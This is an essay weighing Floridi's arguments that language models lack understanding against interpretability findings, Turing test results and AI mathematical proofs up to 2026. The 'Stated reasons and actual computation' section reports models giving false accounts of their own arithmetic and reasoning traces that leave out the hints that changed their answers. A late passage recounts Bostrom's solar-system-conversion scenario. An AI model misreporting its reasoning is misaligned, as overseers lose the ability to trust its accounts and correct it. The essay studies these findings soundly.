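In 2020 Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italy tried out GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model with 175 billion parameters. Their paper, *GPT‑3*, begins with a robotic lawnmower called Ambrogio and a woman called Alice. Nobody can tell from a mown lawn which of them mowed it. Similarly, they call a question "irreversible" if the answer doesn't reveal what kind of thing gave it. Sums, questions about capital cities and yes-or-no questions are all irreversible. The answer to a "reversible" question does reveal its source, because answering well requires understanding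 meaning and context, and perhaps experience. One of their examples is "how many feet can you fit in a shoe?"

They think that failing to answer such questions shows a machine isn't intelligent, but that answering them correctly doesn't show that it is, just as mowing a lawn well doesn't make Ambrogio like Alice.

They then gave GPT-3 three kinds of prompt:

- Mathematics. For "solve for x: x + 4 = 10" it gave 6, which is right. For x + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000 instead of 60000.
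- Meaning. When they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it produced irrelevant text.
- Ethics. When they asked what it thought about black people, it produced racist remarks. It also regularly endorsed stereotypes in their other prompts.

Floridi and Chiriatti conclude that GPT-3 is about as intelligent as "an old typewriter", although they think it writes better than many people. Its continuations of an unfinished Jane Austen novel and a sonnet by Dante impressed them.

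By Floridi and Chiriatti's own distinction, only the shoe question bears on whether GPT-3 understands what it writes. They say that an answer to a mathematical question, even a wrong one, doesn't show who or what produced it, so the answer of 50000 isn't evidence about understanding. GPT-3's racist remarks don't set it apart from people either, as Floridi and Chiriatti admit when they joke that it passed the "racist Turing Test".

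The shoe question is a better test, but its result is hard to interpret. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text, and a text that contains a question often doesn't go on to answer it. The network may have learned nothing useful about shoes, or the prompt may just have failed to elicit what it had learned. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to Floridi and Chiriatti, adds that performance was still improving steadily as models grew, without the diminishing returns one would expect. One model's failures were therefore weak evidence of what later models would do.

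### Laura and the parrots

In 2023, ChatGPT failed when Floridi asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The question contains its own answer, because the only daughter of Laura's mother must be Laura. Floridi compares most such errors to newly discovered security holes, which last only until the maker fixes them.

This comparison suggests varying the names and family relationships in the test, because a single question can't show whether ChatGPT has learned more than one answer. If further training had only taught it to reply "Laura", it would still fail when asked about Tom's father's only son. If it could answer for any name and any similar relationship, it would have acquired something more general.

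The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It describes systems that string together pieces of language according to probability, without regard to meaning. Floridi objects that language models do more than repeat, and thinks they are more like a search engine's autocomplete. He also compares them to a street conjuror in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, who stuffs rough fibre into his mouth and pulls out endless ribbon.

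None of these comparisons explains how the network turns its training text into new text. Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they warn that such dismissive descriptions may lead people to conclude that the only real risk is taking the machines too seriously, and so to overlook what the machines can do.

### Form without meaning

John Searle's Chinese Room argument underlies Floridi's examples. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the book to send back correct answers. Searle concludes that following rules for handling symbols is not enough to understand them.

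Floridi told Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, that Searle "was and is right". He asked them to imagine a 5,000-piece jigsaw of Copacabana. A person starts from the picture and looks for pieces of sea or sky. An AI turns all the pieces over and fits them together by shape alone. It may finish the puzzle, and an onlooker who sees only the result will assume it recognised the beach.

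Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and conclude that nobody can learn it from the words alone.

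Bender and Koller's bear example predicts where the machine will fail, which Floridi's jigsaw does not. Yet current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. Bender and Koller could reply that an octopus with access to a library would still not know what a bear is. That may be true, but their argument would then be only a claim about reference and would no longer predict failure in an emergency.

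The jigsaw analogy is flawed in a different way, because the shapes of the pieces have nothing to do with the picture, so nobody can learn about the beach by studying them. The order of words in a text, however, depends heavily on what the text is about. Suppose that in a story, Maria puts her keys in a drawer, moves them to her coat and goes out for lunch, and the next sentence begins "She took the keys out of her". A system will make fewer errors if it predicts "coat" more often than "drawer", and one way to do this is to keep track of the keys. Training on form can therefore reward a network for representing content. Whether networks do represent content is an empirical question, which neither the jigsaw nor the octopus example can settle.

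### The symbol grounding problem

A separate difficulty is how symbols refer to things. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other symbols. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up one unknown word and find only more unknown words. A human reader can always supply the meanings, but Harnad wanted to know how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself.

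In 2005 Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a strict condition for any solution, which they call zero semantical commitment:

1. The solution may not assume that the machine already has meanings built in.
2. It may not let someone who already understands the symbols put meanings in from outside.

The machine may have sensors, learning algorithms and other resources of its own, as long as these do not already contain meanings. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and found that all broke this condition.

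Harnad's own proposal was one of the eight. To examine it, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot named PERC that looks at the world through a camera, uses a neural network to find what similar images have in common, and attaches a name to each group. Taddeo and Floridi ask where PERC would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If people train the network on examples they have chosen and corrected, they have supplied the category. If the network sorts the images unaided, people have still built in biases towards certain features and have to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

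Children seem to fail this condition too. They learn "dog" from adults who already know the word, and evolution has probably given them some biases about what to notice. Taddeo and Floridi can answer that they want to explain how meaning first arises, and that such an explanation can't take meaning for granted. This is a reasonable demand on a theory, but it doesn't imply that a machine which learns from people uses words without meaning, just as it doesn't imply this about a child.

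*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* jokes that AI researchers would respond to the problem by saying they "couldn't care less" and are "doing just fine". The paper calls this answer unsatisfactory and supports Floridi's attempt to clarify the problem. Language model developers have nonetheless done roughly what the joke describes, succeeding without a solution, and Floridi has since tried to explain how that was possible.

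### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem. People have already connected words to the world by seeing and handling things and by answering to each other for what they say. Language models pick up patterns in the text people have written. On this account, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is true.

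The paper expresses part of this in mathematics. Let *h* be a person's situation, meaning what they know and what they want to find out. Let *P*_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable content, and *P*_AI(*h*) the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The model is sound for *h* if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*),

so that everything in its answer is also in the human set. Suppose someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the human set is light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and soil is a hallucination, the usual term for something a model makes up.

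This definition measures whether a model keeps to its sources. That is useful to an airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy, as Air Canada's did, but the definition counts some correct answers as failures. When a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna gave working advice on the Python programming language, Floridi and colleagues classed this as the same kind of failure, because the company's own material didn't cover Python. A model that proved a new theorem would also count as hallucinating, unless the idealised person could have derived it from the same sources. So an unsound answer in this sense doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding.

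The diagram in the paper has an arrow for people's experience of the world but no such arrow for the model. The missing arrow is a premise, so the mathematics can't prove that models lack contact with the world. The argument for that claim comes in the paper's replies to objections.

One objection, from the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, is that training may give some of a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection is second-hand, because it passes through text by people who have made the connection themselves. But much human knowledge is second-hand too. Most people know of Napoleon only through a long chain of books and teachers, and Floridi and colleagues accept testimony as a way for people to ground their words. They therefore need some further difference to exclude a model at the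 end of the same chain, and they offer two: people take responsibility for their claims, and people have experience.

The other main objection is that newer systems also learn from images, or control robots. Floridi and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and others, in which models that process both pictures and text used the contents of a scene to predict the matching word better than word frequencies alone would allow. The experimenters found parts of the network that carried this information, and switching some of them off made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues call this a more complex form of circumvention. They argue that an image file is still a representation, so the model has only connected one set of representations with another.

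This reply proves too much. A camera turns light into numbers, and an eye turns it into nerve signals. If processing signals from a sensor is not contact with the world, it is hard to see how human vision qualifies. Floridi and colleagues would say that human vision also involves experience. But the argument then depends on conscious grasp, and no improvement in cameras or robots could count as evidence of reference. They do admit that it remains contentious whether sufficiently sophisticated contact through sensors and movement could one day amount to grounding.

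### Explanations that look like inferences

A second paper from the same month, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025), concerns reasoning, so it bears more on whether language models have a working model of what they discuss. It focuses on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it has rained. In the closely related inference to the best explanation, a person compares several possible causes and chooses the one that best fits the facts.

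Floridi and colleagues give an example in which Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. A language model generates two explanations, that he slipped on the coffee and hit his head or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and its output describes slipping as plausible. This looks like abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to a likely explanation. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model has only learned what explanations usually look like and which causes people usually mention. They describe such models as having a "stochastic core" (one that involves chance) and an "abductive appearance".

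They cite several kinds of failure as evidence for this. Models that solve a puzzle may fail when someone changes it slightly. Models also tend to offer an explanation even when the right answer is that nobody can tell, and they can assert something in one context and deny it in another. Above all, a model working on its own proposes hypotheses without testing them.

They answer the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks by arguing that a student who has seen enough worked examples can solve new problems in the same format without understanding them. They also deny that newer "reasoning" models are fundamentally different. GPT-5.1, the latest in its series when they wrote, produces hidden working before it answers, but it writes this working one piece of text at a time, as it writes everything else.

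The failures are real evidence, though many of the studies they cite tested models that are now well out of date. The contrast between core and appearance is less convincing. "Stochastic" describes how a model chooses its next word from a set of probabilities, and says little about how the network arrived at them. The paper itself mentions philosophers who think that inference to the best explanation is a rough version of Bayes' theorem, which says that

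*P*(*h* | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*).

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to how well it predicts the evidence multiplied by how probable it was beforehand. If slipping in a kitchen is three times as common as fainting there, and each is equally likely to leave spilt coffee and an unconscious man, then slipping is three times as likely to be the explanation. A network that computed this would be doing statistics and drawing an abductive inference at the same time.

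The point about testing has also weakened. A coding agent can propose a cause for a bug, change the program and run it, then try another explanation if the bug remains. Floridi and colleagues say that a model's need for extra systems to check its ideas proves their point, but people also need instruments and experiments to check their own.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a language model computes. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review the field's findings and argue that they make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models only imitate surface patterns.

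A neural network uses the same artificial neurons to represent many different things, so a single neuron rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity in one layer as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. In 2024 a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

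The team checked the Golden Gate Bridge feature in three ways. It activated for different descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and for photographs of it. It activated most strongly only for that bridge, though related things could activate it weakly. When the team forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The last check matters most because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features that a network really uses.

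The best-known evidence for a working model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is where. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had withheld from training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

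Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board, because a complex probe might be computing part of the board state.

Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt in 2023. They guessed that the network recorded discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of whoever was about to move, and not as black and white. Simple probes now worked almost perfectly. Such a probe computes

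**w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity, **w** is a direction the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant. For each square, the researchers used one direction for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty", and took whichever gave the highest score. A weighted sum like this is far too simple to work out an Othello position from a list of moves, so the network must already have done so. Li and colleagues had also edited the network's activity to change the state of a square, and its predictions changed to suit the altered board.

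The Othello result shows that a system trained only to predict the next symbol can build and use a model of the situation the symbols describe. Generalising from Othello to the world is harder, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

In Anthropic's later paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used an intermediate step that the prompt did not mention, and had not relied only on Dallas and Austin often appearing together. The team also found a more direct route from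 Dallas to Austin operating at the same time. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't show how common such intermediate steps are.

### Which kinds of understanding the evidence reaches

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three grades. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects things by facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can track changes, as the Othello network does. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

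Some small networks reach the highest grade on simple tasks. During training, a network may seem only to memorise its examples for a long time, and then abruptly begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had grokked addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where counting past the last number returns to zero, much as hours do on a clock. The network had turned the two numbers into angles *a* and *b* and combined them with rules such as

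cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

This gives the right answer for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that models still use cruder methods, such as memorised phrases and shallow rules of thumb, alongside the better ones. This makes sense of the conflicting evidence, because a model may use a general method for one question and a shortcut for another that looks much the same. An impressive success or a silly mistake therefore doesn't show what the model does in general.

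A sceptic can still object to the word "understanding". A weather program stores a number for wind speed and uses it in every forecast, but nobody thinks it understands wind. Beckmann and Queloz therefore need to show more than that a system has a representation and uses it. Their best candidate for the further requirement is the range of new situations in which the system can use the representation, which is wide for a language model and very narrow for a weather program. Still, their conclusion depends partly on how they define understanding, just as Floridi's depends on how he defines intelligence.

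The evidence therefore supports the view that language models have a working model of the world, at least for some tasks. This counts against the claim by Floridi, Morley and colleagues that data correlations alone drive the process, with no reference to such a model. The evidence is also relevant to the sense of understanding that matters most to AI risk researchers, since planning requires a model of what would happen.

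The same evidence is much less decisive about reference. Training has shaped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to respond to the bridge in many forms. This could be enough to make the feature about the bridge on Mollo and Millière's view, but not on Floridi's, because the model's connection to the bridge comes from people. Both sides can accept all the experimental results and still disagree, because they differ over what reference requires.

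None of the experiments tests whether a model consciously understands what it writes, and a model's statements about itself help little. Claude normally said that it had no physical form, but when researchers amplified one of its internal features, it said that it was a bridge. Only the first statement is true, but both came from a network trained to produce suitable text, and neither is evidence of what, if anything, the model experienced.

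### Stated reasons and actual computation

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think the whole debate rests on a mistaken assumption that a real nature lies behind the appearance. In *ChatGPT* (2023), they place Floridi and Blake Lemoine on opposite sides. Lemoine was the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or close to it. Both sides make the assumption and disagree only about what that real nature is. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace the assumption to Plato's story of prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality, and propose to drop it. They would rather treat a text as the joint product of a person, a technology and a language, and ask who has the power to decide which meanings it includes.

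This is a useful way to think about authorship. A teacher can decide how much credit a student deserves for an essay written with ChatGPT by looking at what each contributed, without settling whether ChatGPT understands anything. But for other purposes, people need to know whether a model's apparent understanding matches its internal workings.

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the answer while another computed that the last digit must be 5. Combining the two results gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned this explanation from human writing, separately from learning how to add.

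The explanation had the right form but was false, which partly supports Floridi, Morley and colleagues. However, a real method produced the answer, so the false explanation doesn't show that no reasoning took place. People also often give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision.

The same gap appears in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

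## What capability progress since 2020 shows about the predicted limits

Dated forecasts can eventually be checked, though experiments may never settle what a network understands. Floridi and the people he calls singularitarians have both made several claims about what machines can or will do.

| Year | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: in about fifty years, an average questioner will fail to spot the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes | Wrong about the date, but models had passed this mark by 2025 |
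| 1965 | Good: more likely than not, someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Three years left |
| 2013 | Eric Schmidt of Google: many people in AI think a computer is within five years of passing the Turing test | Wrong if taken as a forecast |
| 2015 | Floridi: no program will win the Loebner Prize gold medal before 16 July 2018 | Right |
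| 2020 | Floridi: another AI winter is predictable | None so far, but Floridi gave no date |
| 2022 | Floridi: no AI has ever passed the Turing test | Fair at the time, but out of date by 2025 |
| 2022 | Floridi: machines will do more and more tasks, some of them beyond human abilities | Right |
| 2022 | Floridi: Moore's law no longer holds without significant innovations | AI progress sped up anyway |
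| 2024 | Floridi: AI is a bubble that will burst | Floridi gave no date |

Neither side predicted dates well. Floridi's best forecast was that machines would take over more and more tasks, which is also the one his opponents have least reason to dispute.

### The aubergine bet and the Turing test

In the usual form of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Floridi answered Schmidt's remark with a bet. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner gold medal by the end of Schmidt's five years, but no program did.

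The bet was even safer than it looked, because the Loebner Prize reserved its gold medal for a program that could handle pictures and sound as well as text. It offered a silver medal for success in text alone. The contest has since closed, so nobody can win either medal.

In 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Floridi called the Turing test "a really, very low bar" that no AI had ever got over. He added that all programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s. He was thinking of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions. After telling the story of the chatbot Tay, he wrote that this was the state of AI "for any realistically foreseeable future", and cited the Loebner Prize and the Turing test as examples.

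Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version of the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each of their 284 participants held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a human would be chosen half the time. The results were:

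- GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang: 73%
- Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions: 56%
- GPT-4.5 without the character: 36%
- ELIZA: 23%
- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the character: 21%

When judges compared a real person with GPT-4.5 playing a persona, they picked the machine as the human nearly three times out of four. This shows that the best programs are no longer slightly improved versions of ELIZA.

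The result is still limited. Each test lasted only five minutes, and the judges were students and paid online participants, most of whom made small talk. Floridi had complained of judges who asked whether the program liked ice cream, and some of these conversations were probably no more probing. An expert judge with two hours might well have been better at identifying the program. GPT-4.5 also lost clearly when it was not playing the character.

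Floridi's view already allowed for this outcome, because he always said that passing the Turing test was necessary for a form of intelligence but not sufficient. He compared it to a driving test. Alice is not a safe driver if she fails, but she may still be an unsafe one if she passes. This argument is reasonable, and it means that passing the test doesn't prove GPT-4.5 is intelligent.

But passing a necessary test does count for something. Let *I* be the hypothesis that a system has the relevant form of intelligence. If every such system would pass, then *P*(pass | *I*) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

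*P*(*I* | pass) = *P*(*I*) / *P*(pass).

Unless every system passes, *P*(pass) is below 1 and the probability of *I* goes up, though perhaps not by much. If it was 1% beforehand, and half of all unintelligent systems would also pass, it rises to about 2%. Floridi can therefore call the result weak evidence, but he can't say it is no evidence, especially as he described the test as a way to check whether AI was getting any closer.

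### Winters, bubbles and transistors

An AI winter is a period when funding and public interest decline after inflated hopes. One occurred in the late 1970s and another around 1990. In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), Floridi called another winter predictable, noting that people who use the metaphor of seasons should expect them to return.

He predicted that businesses and journalists would lose some of their enthusiasm for AI and face what it can and cannot do, and he warned that the backlash might lead people to discard useful technology. He did not predict that the methods would stop improving. But as a forecast about money and attention, his prediction has done badly so far, since both grew enormously after ChatGPT.

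*Why the AI Hype Is Another Tech Bubble* (Floridi, 2024) compares AI with five earlier bubbles, including the dot-com boom and cryptocurrency. Common features include speculation that runs ahead of reality, new ways of justifying high valuations, many small investors and weak regulation. Floridi also accepts that AI could transform a great deal.

Floridi's warning about AI share prices has little bearing on what machines can do. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many companies, but the internet kept growing. If AI shares collapsed tomorrow, Floridi would deserve credit for the warning, but the programs would work as well as before. A crash could slow later progress by cutting funding for research and chips, which is a better reason for AI risk researchers to take an interest in it.

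The point about Moore's law has more to do with capability. In 2015 Floridi thought the law might well hold for the foreseeable future, but by 2022 he was writing that it no longer held without significant innovations. Transistors can shrink only so far before they melt. A reader could easily conclude that AI would slow down too.

AI did not slow down, partly because developers can also improve it by buying more chips and finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated this number.

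If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years the same chips can achieve what would once have taken nine times as many. Moore's law at its best would only have doubled the number of transistors on a chip in that time.

Floridi warns that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons" to say yes. This warning applies to Kaplan, whose company sells the models. But Kaplan also says that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of chips could still hold progress back.

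### From wrong sums to the Riemann hypothesis

The record is clearest in mathematics. When Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3 in 2020, it got a one-step equation wrong, and in 2023 Floridi still listed simple mathematics among the tasks that were sometimes hard for language models. Both reports were accurate, but they were a very poor guide to how models would perform over the next few years.

By May 2025 a team of mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any single result with a few months' work. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher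 who was stuck on a proof but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Eight months later an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He proposed that this number is at most *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. This ε is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the conjecture is false. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

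The model had used advanced results from algebraic number theory on a problem in geometry. Floridi describes language models as combining old material into new text, which arguably covers this. But that description also covers much of what mathematicians admire in each other's work, so it no longer suggests any particular limit.

In September 2026 OpenAI's model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are "fatally flawed", in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. People had solved only one of the seven before.

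OpenAI followed this in October with more than 700 manuscripts at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

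The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough values of *s*, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...,

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to other values, including complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

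An unreleased version of Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed. Anthropic reported that it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Mathematically, this was fair, because even a proof that the proportion was 100% would have left room for exceptions, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares even though almost no whole numbers are squares.

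On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) puts its length at 250,000 pages. The volunteers who maintain Lean certified the proof within a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. Floridi's warning about people with financial reasons does not apply here, because the proof can be checked without trusting Anthropic.

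Well-informed people had not expected this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. That forecast may have been sensible, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. But it is hard to find an expert who expected the proof sooner than it came.

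A list of successes can overstate AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model behind the October manuscripts had attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Alpöge also worked with Claude for months, although the mathematician says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written without AI. If that proof is correct, humans could solve the problem too.

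### Does enveloping explain the proofs?

Floridi's theory fits AI's progress in mathematics better than his examples do. He argues that AI works best where people have turned an activity into a game with constitutive rules, which determine every acceptable move. The proof assistant Lean does almost exactly this to mathematics. A proof either passes the checker or fails, so a machine can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the results without a person marking them. A reader of this theory in 2020 could have predicted that AI would succeed early at research mathematics, though Floridi seems not to have drawn that conclusion.

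But the explanation is incomplete. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate result at any point. Lean's rules determine whether a finished proof is correct, but not which ideas to try. A system that finds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must be extremely good at choosing among possible ideas, whatever that skill is called.

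It is harder to say how far the skill extends. Williams raises the possibility that it doesn't go much beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is a modern form of the worry about climbing trees to reach the moon. It is a good worry, because a proof checker can't check a wedding plan, and the plan's flaws may not become apparent until the wedding day.

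Still, the capabilities in question are much greater than in 2022, when Floridi doubted that anything important could develop from the skills needed to park a car. The open question in 2026 is whether something important can develop from the skills needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and do a programmer's work for a day.

### The singularitarians' own forecasts

The table also includes failed predictions from the other side. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and what Turing thought would take fifty years took closer to seventy-five. Floridi jokes that people who predict AI seem to count in multiples of five because we evolved five fingers. Schmidt had spoken of five years, Turing of fifty and Hawking of a hundred. Kurzweil's 2029 is an exception, but Floridi notes that it falls just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday.

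That gives some reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. Floridi wished singularitarians would put something at stake, and Kurzweil has. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The terms call for two-hour interviews, so the five-minute Turing tests of 2025 don't settle the bet. Kurzweil's chances still look far better than they did when Floridi wrote.

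Warnings about AI featured the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that is asked to prove it and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. After Alpöge's announcement, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", as Williams reports, and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland had once spoken of not wanting to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis. After the announcement, Sutherland called it a human triumph and a day for celebration.

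A machine produced the proof without destroying the solar system. This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose story was about what a superintelligence would do if the proof were its only goal, not about how much intelligence the proof would take. But it counts against the idea, expressed in Sutherland's old remark, that a machine able to do this would have to be terrifying in every other way too. A company could own such a machine and still have no AI that surpassed people at everything.

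Yudkowsky's claim is harder to assess. A canary gives warning before the miners are in trouble, so the absence of a disaster in the following two weeks is no evidence against the warning. To make it testable, Yudkowsky would have to say what should happen next and by when. Floridi can fairly ask for this, since he has been accused of the same vagueness.

### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

Good's argument depends on machines helping to design better machines, and there is now better evidence about this. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came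 from AI helping with the research.

If that is right, language models have passed a test that Floridi's self-parking car never could. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. "Well-specified tasks" also excludes the vague and messy tasks that make up a lot of ordinary work.

Doubling the pace once is not an intelligence explosion either. David Thorstad makes the most careful case against expecting one in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people.

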